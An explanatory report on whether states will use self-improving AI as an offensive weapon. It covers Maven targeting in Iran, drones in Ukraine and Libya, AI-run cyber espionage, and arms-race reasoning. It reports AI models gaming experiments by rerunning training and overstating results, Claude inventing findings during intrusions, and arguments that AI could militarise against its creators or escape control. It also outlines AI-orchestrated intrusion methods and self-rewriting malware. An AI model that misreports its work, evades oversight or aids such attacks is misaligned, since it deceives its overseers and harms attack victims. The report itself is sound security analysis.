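# Will States Use Self-Improving AI as an Offensive Weapon? The Pressures and the Restraints

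## What a self-improving offensive system is, and the argument that states will use one

A self-improving system is an AI system that raises its own capability by changing its code, its learned parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or its successors. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed such systems since the 1960s, mostly to ask how fast machine intelligence might grow. The narrower question for international security is whether states, or other actors such as armed groups, are likely to use self-improving systems to attack, either physically with drones and missiles or through computer networks.

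The question arises now because AI companies use their own models to speed up the research that produces the next models, and armed forces are adding AI to drones, targeting and cyber operations. There is little public evidence of the two being combined in a single weapon. Researchers have directly observed partial self-improvement, but only at civilian companies, and the claim that states will turn it into a weapon rests on theory.

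### Three separate properties

Discussions of AI weapons often conflate self-improvement, autonomy and offence. Self-improvement concerns where a system's capability comes from. Autonomy concerns who decides to strike. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a similar description in September 2026. Offence concerns what people do with a system. Offensive deployment means using it to attack an adversary, as distinct from developing, testing or holding it.

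Autonomy, offensive use and self-improvement can each occur without the others. The radar-guided guns that have defended warships since the 1970s can fire at incoming missiles on their own, but they are defensive and their software does not learn. A language model that helps a company train its next language model takes part in self-improvement but is not a weapon. An operator who asks the same model for attack code and approves every step of the attack is using it offensively but not autonomously. Evidence about one property is therefore of little use in judging the others. For example, an army that buys autonomous drones has accepted that a machine may pick targets, but it may not accept a machine whose behaviour keeps changing after it has been tested.

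Definitions of self-improvement vary in strictness. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave a strict one in a talk published by his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), in which he said a self-improving AI "understands its own behavior and is able to make changes to itself". A definition for weapons is better without the requirement of understanding, since blind trial and error can also make a system more dangerous. It should still require improvement, because a system that learns from misleading data planted by an enemy changes itself for the worse.

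### A ladder of self-modification

Systems differ in how much of their own improvement they carry out, and in how much of it a person approves.

| Form of change | What changes | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed software | Nothing after release | People, once, before release |
| Retraining | Learned parameters, between missions | People, for each new version |
| Field learning | Learned behaviour, during a mission | Nobody, change by change |
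| Rewriting its own tools and code | The software through which the system acts, sometimes the code that directs it | Nobody, or people who set limits in advance |
| Designing successors | An entire new system, more capable than the last | Anything from close human direction to none |

Retraining is not self-improvement, because people make the improvements. A system that learns in the field is self-improving when the change makes it better at its task and lasts. The ladder is clear enough in principle but harder to apply in four cases.

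The first example is a munition with fixed target recognition. Its makers trained a model on images of armoured vehicles and then froze it. The munition may be fully autonomous, and it uses machine learning, but it does not learn after deployment, so the model in use is the same one that was tested.

A drone whose model people update every night is harder to classify. Engineers collect the day's video, label it, retrain the model, check it and load a new version by morning. This is still retraining as long as somebody can examine the new version and reject it, though an enemy who sees the weapon adapt within a day might well call it self-improving. If the engineers hand their jobs to an AI system that selects the data, runs the training and writes the test report, and an officer approves the result with one keystroke, the approval has become a formality. The model still doesn't change in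 flight, but the drone and its update process together are now close to a self-improving system.

A drone swarm learns in flight only if success or loss changes the rules it follows, so that it later responds differently to the same situation. This is field learning, and it is close to the "evolution" that China has proposed as one mark of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. Drones that only share positions, update a common map and divide up a lost neighbour's targets are not learning in this sense, because they apply fixed rules to new information and would act the same way if the situation recurred.

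The last case is a cyber agent that writes new tools during an intrusion. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by operating software. Suppose it meets a defence it cannot pass and writes a program that gets through. This alone is little evidence of self-improvement, because all coding models write programs, and an agent that discards the program is no more capable than before. The agent does become more capable if it reuses the program and builds further tools on it, or if it rewrites the instructions that organise its own work. Its capability has then risen even though the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, have not changed.

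Self-replication can be mistaken for self-improvement. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises a 2025 argument by Dubber and Lazar about "military AI cyber agents", which plan and carry out cyber operations from start to finish. These agents draw on self-replication, distributed computing and redundant data, three properties of cyberspace that physical weapons cannot use. A thousand copies can search a thousand networks, and a defender may never find them all, but each copy is only as skilled as the original. A state could lose the ability to recall such an agent even if the agent never improved.

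The four cases leave out one arrangement. A state could run a self-improving system in a guarded laboratory, have it design better guidance software or attack code, and deploy only frozen versions of the results. The state would gain from self-improvement while the deployed weapon stayed fixed. Whether this counts as "using self-improving AI as a weapon" is partly a question of definition, but the arrangement also matters in practice because it is the obvious alternative to fielding a system that changes in use.

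### How far self-improvement has come by late 2026

The idea at the top of the ladder dates back to at least 1964, when the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts Good's prediction and describes two readings of what AI companies are now doing. Some observers see the early stages of such an explosion, while others see ordinary software tools used in work that people still direct.

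The most detailed look inside a company came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

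Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

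A second METR study, of public models, measures "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original plot, the horizon doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

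Epoch AI, a research group, tested more directly whether a model can invent a better way to train models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. Their task was to devise a new method that beat a strong baseline. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. Its method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores at equal running time. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

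Both models overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and in its working notes Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models also fell short of SDPO, although their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. They add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that scores would have been far lower a year earlier. For a weapon, the false reporting may matter more than the low score, because an armed force would depend on some measure of whether each change was an improvement, and here the systems gamed the measure.

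People who have read the same evidence disagree about what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that by simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI generation builds the next, may be less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that work inside companies is nothing like the benchmarks. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths inferred from METR's trend are 33 times those OpenAI reports from its internal work and 41 times Google's. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that even agents with better judgement might be limited by computing power or the need for slow physical experiments.

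Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the full automation of AI research from an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after automation. Both sides tend to treat these as one event. An explosion depends on a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which in turn yields more capable models. In a simplified version, each gain in capability leads, one turn of the loop later, to a further gain g times as large. If g is 0.5, an initial gain of 10 points brings 5 more, then 2.5, and so on, and the total levels off at 20. If g exceeds 1, each gain is larger than the last. Davidson thinks METR's findings suggest that automation is much closer but raise the odds of an explosion only moderately, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit how much the added labour increases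 total research effort.

On this evidence, leading companies are partway onto the top rung. AI does much of the work of building its successors wherever a computer can check the result, while people still choose most of the questions and catch the bad answers. How much of this would carry over to weapons can only be inferred. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, the training method behind the gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Software can check in seconds whether a piece of attack code opened a test machine, but it takes far longer to learn whether a drone's new tactic helped win a battle, and the tactic's effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened that day. On present evidence, self-improvement should come to cyber attack well before it comes to physical combat.

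### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting states to use such systems has four premises:

1. Some state or other actor can build or obtain a self-improving system fit for attack.
2. The system offers a military advantage over whatever that actor could use instead.
3. Competition or fear will push at least one such actor to use it.
4. No restraint will reliably stop that actor.

If all four hold, at least one actor will attack with a self-improving system. This conclusion would be true even if nearly every government held back, which gives the argument much of its force. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a first offensive deployment is 2% in any year and that the years are independent. Over thirty years the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. With a yearly chance of 0.2% it is about 6%. Imperfect restraints can therefore change the answer a good deal,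 and "reliably" in the fourth premise covers a wide range of outcomes. Independence is also doubtful, because a crisis raises the risk for several states at once and a well-kept norm lowers it for all of them.

The second premise is easy to get wrong because it depends on comparing a self-improving system with the best alternative. For a capable state, that is a fixed model that people retrain every night, or frozen software from a self-improving laboratory. A swarm that learns in flight therefore has to outperform one that was updated the day before. It might do so if the enemy changes frequencies or decoys within the hour and communications with home are cut. If the enemy adapts over weeks, learning in flight could add almost no advantage but would still add risk.

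The premises also have to hold for the same kind of system. Systems that learn in the field are comparatively easy to build, but the advantage they give may be small. A system that designs ever more capable successors could in principle give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for the owner to impose its will on all others and keep doing so, but nobody has shown that such a system exists. The argument fails if it relies on modest learning drones to show feasibility and on superintelligence to show military value. This mistake is easy to miss because "self-improving AI" can refer to both.

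The third premise combines two different pressures, competition and fear. A state may deploy such a system because it expects to lose ground steadily to rivals that do, a situation economists and political scientists have modelled as a race, or because it thinks a particular rival is about to strike. The fourth premise covers everything that might hold a state back: its own officers' wish to control their weapons, limits on who can get the technology, legal and moral norms, and the threat of retaliation or sabotage. Each of these can matter without being perfect, but the argument holds only if all of them together fail to stop at least one actor that has both the means and the motive.

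### Where the argument comes from

No single author set out all four premises in this form. The argument about pressure comes from Omohundro, whose paper opens by claiming that military and economic pressures are driving the rapid development of autonomous systems. He first presented the paper as a keynote in Oxford in December 2012, according to Self-Aware Systems. An accompanying post, *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), argues that a human in the loop limits new actions to human timescales, and that acting faster can be a huge advantage in competitive settings. Omohundro's economic example is high-frequency trading, but he says the pressure is strongest in military conflict, citing Israel's Iron Dome missile defence and cyber warfare. He also cites a 2010 US Air Force report that predicted humans would be the weakest link in a wide array of systems by 2030.

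Omohundro's argument is about autonomy, and his main military example is defensive. One can extend the argument to self-improvement by reasoning that if waiting for a person to approve each shot takes too long, waiting for a person to approve each software change may too. This is plausible for electronic and cyber warfare, where methods go out of date quickly. It is weaker elsewhere, because a shot may have to come within seconds while a new software version can often wait for hours. Omohundro also did not think the outcome inevitable. His *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013) proposes using formal methods (mathematical proof of how software behaves) to build limited systems that are provably safe.

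In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger start from the AI's own goals instead. A convergent goal is one that very different systems would all pursue because it serves almost any final aim. Turchin and Denkenberger reason that an AI with goals unlimited in space or time will come into conflict with others who could block those goals, and will therefore seek the means to defeat them. The opponents they list are the AI's own creators, nation states, other teams building AI, and other AIs. Even a benevolent system could become a military one this way. They define militarisation broadly enough to cover any instruments "able to kill the opponent or change his will without negotiations".

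Turchin and Denkenberger expect a military project that cooperates with people to have an early advantage over civilian ones, so the machine's drive to arm itself would merge with the state's interest in AI. They also describe a rush to start that could involve states. A team that learns another's system has begun improving itself may launch its own before it is ready. They calculate that if a thousand teams succeeded at random times over a year, about eight hours would separate the first from the second, though they concede that most of today's teams are working on narrower systems. With ten serious teams, the same arithmetic gives about a month. If an early lead grows as systems improve, the first user would become dominant. If it shrinks, there would be several armed systems of similar strength. They report that Nick Bostrom expects the lead to grow, while Roman Yampolskiy's arguments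 suggest that it may shrink.

Turchin and Denkenberger argue mostly by analogy. They cite religions and communism, as good ideas that built armies, and two telephone patents filed on the same day. Their main inference also depends heavily on the system having "unlimited goals". A system that an air force directs to disable one radar network and then stop does not have such goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes an earlier step, the assumption that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves. An AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same problem its own makers faced, since it cannot be sure that the successor will share its goals. If Salib is right, the machine-driven version of the argument is much weaker. The objection does not weaken the version about states, because a government can order a system to improve itself even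 if the system would not otherwise have done so.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues returned the focus to governments' choices. They treat an "AI race" as a separate danger from "rogue AIs" that escape human control. In the race, militaries hand more and more decisions to AI because they fear losing to rivals who do the same, and leaders may accept a risk to everyone rather than the defeat of their own side. This is nearly identical to the third premise. They support this claim about incentives with history and analogy, and it applies more to military AI in general than to systems that modify themselves.

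### A state's choice, an escape and a seizure

These writers mix three kinds of event that call for different evidence. A government might decide to attack with a self-improving system, a system might escape its developers and do harm that no government ordered, or a system might seize weapons that people had built and deployed for their own purposes. The four premises concern only the first kind. The third premise, which is about the motives of states, has no role in an escape, which requires a failure of containment and a system that acts on it. Much of what Turchin and Denkenberger describe is escape and seizure, so their reasons for thinking military AI almost inevitable cannot simply be added to the reasons for thinking that a government will order an attack.

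The restraints also differ. Threats of retaliation may deter a government, which has cities and an economy to lose, but they do not contain a system that has already escaped its controls. The protections against such a system are secure computers, careful testing and a working off switch.

In some cases, deliberate use and loss of control are hard to separate. A state might deploy a system deliberately and then lose control of it, meaning that those responsible can no longer predict, correct or stop it. The state would have chosen the attack, but the later damage would go beyond what it chose. Fear of this outcome is one reason a state might not deploy such a system. An agent could also escape from a military test range and enter a foreign power grid without anyone ordering it to. The foreign government would see an intrusion from a rival's military network and would have to decide how to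 respond before it knew whether the intrusion was intentional.

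## How close present military and cyber use comes

No state is publicly known to have attacked with an AI system that had improved its own capabilities. Armed forces and state-backed hackers do use AI widely, and some of their uses come closer to this than others. The public evidence is strongest for American targeting in Iran and for cyber espionage with commercial language models. It is less complete for drones in Ukraine and weak for a disputed case in Libya.

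### Maven and the war on Iran

The largest known use of AI in combat involves the Maven Smart System, targeting software that the American company Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel were using the system by September.

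*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven then suggests targets, identifies the unit best placed to strike each one and proposes a munition, and an officer can accept the plan by clicking on a screen. From late 2024 officers could also use Anthropic's Claude within Maven to build and rank target lists, though the Pentagon has since barred the company in a dispute over conditions of use.

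After a strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The list changes because the information has changed. Nothing in Klare's account suggests that Maven also learns from the strike by changing how it ranks targets. Maven has improved a great deal since 2017, when its job was to sort drone footage, but Palantir's engineers made those improvements, so Maven belongs with retraining on the ladder of self-modification.

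Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that they have very little time to do it. In March, Albergotti (2026) found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to take people out of these decisions altogether (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

The worst known failure came on the first day of the war, when two US cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and other counts range from 156 to more than 170. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed the site as military.

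Explanations for the Minab school strike have shifted over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who maintain decades-old target lists for missing new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. An internet search might have turned up the school. On this account, more AI might have prevented the strike. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

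Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role in the strike to the software. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Russian-language account of the same investigation, adds that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. Some staff expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory data by itself. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

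These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. People left an error in the database, the error passed through Maven into a list of recommended targets, and some of those who might have caught it assumed that the software would. How much each failure contributed is unclear. Most of the detail comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to protect themselves or their departments. O'Connor reports that, as of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

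Minab bears on two conditions that a self-improving weapon would need, although it is not evidence about such weapons, since Maven did not change itself. The first condition is meaningful approval. Officers kept the formal power to reject a target, but nobody used it at Minab. An officer with only minutes to approve a new version of a model could be in much the same position.

The second is accurate feedback. Калинин reports that the Pentagon had cut the teams that worked to limit civilian harm by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. A system that learned from its own strikes would depend on those checks. If it counted destroyed targets as successes, it would have scored Minab as a success and become more likely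 to choose similar sites.

The same difficulty applies to the whole war. US forces struck 13,000 targets within 38 days, and by July their commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. But Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A system could likewise keep getting better at finding targets without bringing its owner any closer to winning.

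Interest in military automation has continued since Minab. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts hope that linked databases and automated checks against public maps will reduce such errors, and the Pentagon has since announced a programme for AI agents.

### Drones in Ukraine and Libya

Jamming has led both sides in Ukraine to make their drones more autonomous. It often cuts the radio link between drone and pilot in the last stretch of an attack, so they have added software that tracks the target and steers the drone into it. In most such systems the pilot still picks the target. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. This is Ukraine's account of an enemy weapon, although the agency had captured parts to examine.

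The Ukrainian firms interviewed for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) want a person to make the final decision to strike, because automatic targeting is still unreliable. One drone developer said that Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In the version Air Force Times carried, a Ukrainian maker estimates that automatic targeting captures less than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged. In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, but camouflage also changes.

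Retraining matters so much in Ukraine because a model that learned to recognise tanks from older footage may fail once crews weld cages over them or snow covers the ground. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage by December 2024, according to its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev. Engineers can train new vision models on such footage and load them onto drones. The process can be fast, but people choose the data, start the training and release the result.

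No good public evidence shows that drones in Ukraine learn during a mission. There is reason to doubt that the most common kind does, because it destroys itself on impact and has no later flight in which to use what it learned. It would have to send the lesson to other drones before impact, over the same radio links that jamming cuts. Its small onboard computer can run a trained model but would have difficulty training one, and the training would also require confirmation that the drone had hit the right target. Field learning makes more sense for a reusable drone or a swarm that stays in contact. For the most heavily used drones, an overnight update seems to offer most of the benefit.

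In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces of Libya's Tripoli government had pursued retreating opponents in 2020 with armed drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a data link to its operator, but did not establish that anyone had used it in that mode or that an autonomous attack had killed anyone. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, later said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The case is still often described in discussions of AI weapons as the first autonomous attack on people.

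Wreckage would not easily show whether a person was in control, because the same drone can fly with or without one. Even if the panel's reading is right, Libya would be a case of autonomy but not self-improvement. The Kargu-2 uses machine learning to recognise objects, which some accounts mistake for learning in combat.

### AI-run intrusions and malware that rewrites its own code

Cyber operations offer closer cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of one. In September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent to break into computer networks. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

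The hackers had built a framework that divided each operation into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final selection of data to take.

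Claude kept track of each operation for days and adjusted its next steps to what it had found, but Anthropic describes no lasting gain in its abilities. The hackers could not have changed the model's weights, which stayed on Anthropic's servers. They could have let the agent rewrite the framework around it, but there is no sign that they did. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source security software, and they put their own work into connecting them. The campaign was therefore highly autonomous but sits at or near the bottom of the ladder. A group running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, would be able to change those weights.

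Anthropic had an unusually direct view of what the AI did because it could read the hackers' exchanges with its model, but outsiders cannot check most of its account. The company named no victims and published neither its grounds for blaming China nor technical traces that other defenders could look for. It also sells AI for cyber defence and recommends such use in the same document. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* recounts that security specialists were sceptical at the time. Anthropic did report, against its commercial interest, that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

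In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported an experimental malicious program that came closer to self-modification. The program, which Google called PROMPTFLUX, contacted Google's Gemini model to request new versions of its own code. Antivirus software often recognises a program by its code, so the changes were meant to help PROMPTFLUX avoid detection. One version was designed to rewrite itself completely every hour. Google judged that the program was still in testing and could not yet break into a device or network. Its developer had also disabled the function that would have replaced the old code with the new.

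By design, PROMPTFLUX belongs on the rung for systems that rewrite their own tools and code. It is less clear whether it would have improved itself. Malicious programs have changed their own appearance since about 1990, and a new disguise does not make a program better at anything besides evading detection. Evasion is useful to malware, but to improve at it, the program would have to find out which versions escaped detection and build on those, rather than swap disguises at random.

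In the same publication, Google described a simpler program that, unlike the first, a state had already used. Hackers from Russian military intelligence had deployed it against Ukraine. The program used an open-weight Chinese model to write commands for finding and copying files, but it did not alter itself.

The cases from 2026 show wider use of AI agents but not greater self-improvement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main finding, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), was that criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly had AI carry out large parts of an attack while people supervised. CyberScoop lists a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates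 who ran an "exploit foundry" to produce code that takes advantage of software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, people also tried to use Claude for weapons software, and the cases had links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. None of these summaries mentions an attacking system that made itself more capable.

Most of the state-linked operations were also espionage. Stealing files is hostile, but governments have long tolerated spying more than they tolerate the destruction of a power grid. A state that lets an AI agent copy documents under light supervision has not shown that it would let the agent damage something.

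### What governments say they want

The strongest public statement of intent is a strategy memo dated 9 January from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend.

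Hegseth ordered the department to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". The department's seven leading projects include one for drone swarms, one for AI agents that help plan and run battles, and Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

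Hegseth also wrote that the armed forces must "weaponize learning speed". The rest of the memo describes an organisation that learns, rather than a weapon that learns in the field. Troops try a system and report back within days, engineers and suppliers make changes, and the troops receive an update "faster than the enemy can adapt". The memo has a classified annex, so the public text is not enough to rule out more ambitious work.

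Another of the seven projects, Ender's Foundry, comes closer. It is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and create feedback loops between simulation, development and operations. If AI agents ran most of such a loop, designing tactics, testing them against a simulated enemy and keeping those that won, the result would resemble a self-improving laboratory that releases finished products. Hegseth did not say it would work this way.

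Chinese and Russian leaders have made similar statements with less public detail. China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and in October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership called for more unmanned and intelligent combat forces in its proposals for the next five-year plan. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Russia's defence ministry set up a department for AI in 2022. These statements are good evidence that all three governments want AI in their armed forces quickly, but none of the statements includes a plan for weapons that change themselves.

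### From autonomous to self-improving

The current use of increasingly autonomous AI by states does not show that they will use self-improving AI next.

| Case | What people decided | What changed, and how | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in Iran, 2026 | Each strike, often after a short review | Software, through new versions from engineers | Good on its use, disputed on Minab |
| Drones in Ukraine | Usually the target | Vision models, through retraining between missions | Accounts from makers and from the opposing side |
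| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Nothing known | Weak |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Targets and the main steps of escalation | Plans and attack code, but not the agent's underlying ability | Detailed, but from one company |
| PROMPTFLUX, 2025 | No known attack | Its own code, by design, with the key function disabled | Google's analysis of the program |

If the strongest interpretation of the UN panel's account is right, the Kargu-2 would be the most autonomous of these weapons, but it did not change itself. As far as Google could tell, the program that came closest to changing itself was never used to attack anyone. Armed forces adopted autonomy to solve particular problems, such as jammed radio links or more data than analysts could read, and frozen models solved them. Showing that self-improvement will follow would require identifying a military problem that frequent updates cannot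 solve.

Speed is the usual reason given for removing human review, and Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much time that would save. In one stage of the 2025 campaign, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the result for two to ten minutes. Removing the review would have shortened that stage by roughly 1% to 14%. The hackers would have saved a modest amount of time and lost their main protection against an agent that invented results. The figures leave out any time that finished results spent waiting for review. If a state ran thousands of agents around the clock, its reviewers could become the bottleneck, and the pressure to remove them would then be much stronger.

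The Pentagon's 30-day target has a similar double effect. An armed force that can field a new model every month has less need for a weapon that updates itself. But faster updates leave less time to examine each one, and Minab shows how little a hurried review can catch. Armed forces may therefore reach something close to self-improvement gradually, by automating one step of the update process at a time, without deciding to buy a self-improving weapon. The evidence supports this gradual route better than a sudden jump to weapons that learn in flight.

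Secrecy limits how much the absence of known cases can prove. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst sees a 10% chance that some state has already used a self-improving system in a cyber operation, and a 20% chance that such use would have become public by now. The lack of any report should lower the first estimate only to about 8%. For a drone that leaves wreckage, the chance of discovery might be 50%, and the lack of reports would lower the same 10% estimate to about 5%.

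### Whether it would come first in cyber operations

The first offensive use of self-improving AI is more likely to come in cyber operations, partly because attackers quickly learn whether their code works. They can also change code without a factory. A failed attempt usually kills nobody, and a state can deny responsibility, so an early experiment carries less risk than it would with missiles. State-backed hackers already use AI for most of the hands-on work.

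Some features of cyber operations discourage the use of self-improving AI. An agent that learns by trial and error makes many attempts, and each one may alert the defender. Anthropic noticed the 2025 campaign partly because the activity was so sustained. Spies who want to stay inside a network for years have good reason to prefer a quiet, predictable tool. Claude's invented results are another obstacle, because an agent that records failures as successes will learn the wrong lessons. This problem should shrink as models improve, and it is smaller wherever a computer can check the result. Deniability is also limited, since Anthropic attributed the 2025 campaign to a Chinese group within weeks. Finally, a program that spreads beyond its target, as the NotPetya malware did in 2017, can cause unintended damage.

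A state can avoid most of these problems by keeping the self-improving system in a guarded laboratory and sending out only finished tools. The agents could practise on copies of foreign software, where no defender would see the trial and error, and officers could test each tool before using it. Offensive use of self-improvement will probably take this form first, though this judgement is based on incentives and not on any observed case. It would also be very hard to detect, because a defender who found a tool would see ordinary malware and could not easily tell whether people or a self-improving system had designed it.

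## Competition: why a state might deploy what it would rather not

A government may consider a weapon dangerous, wish nobody had it, and deploy it anyway because it expects a rival to do so. This reasoning is the main argument for the premise that competition or fear will push at least one state to use a self-improving system. It rests on models of how states choose and on comparisons with other kinds of competition.

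### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and provoke matching steps. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies the idea to military AI. He cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who pointed out that a state has no obvious reason to mind when its rival becomes less secure, since a weaker rival may be easier to deter. But if the rival responds by acquiring the same weapon, both states have spent money on it and neither is safer. Both may even be worse off if the weapon makes wars more destructive or harder to stop. Germany took up chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered more while neither army gained much.

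Software makes the dilemma worse because rivals cannot see it. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a drone learns during missions or how capable a laboratory's next system will be. The political scientist Michael Horowitz raised a similar problem with autonomous weapons in *When Speed Kills* (2019). According to Grauer's summary in *Article Review 137* (2020), AI research has both civilian and military uses, so states struggle to judge their rivals' progress. An arms race could follow if fear of those rivals outweighs officers' unease about unproven systems. Horowitz thought this unlikely to upset peacetime stability in the short term but was less sure about the long term.

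### A game between two states

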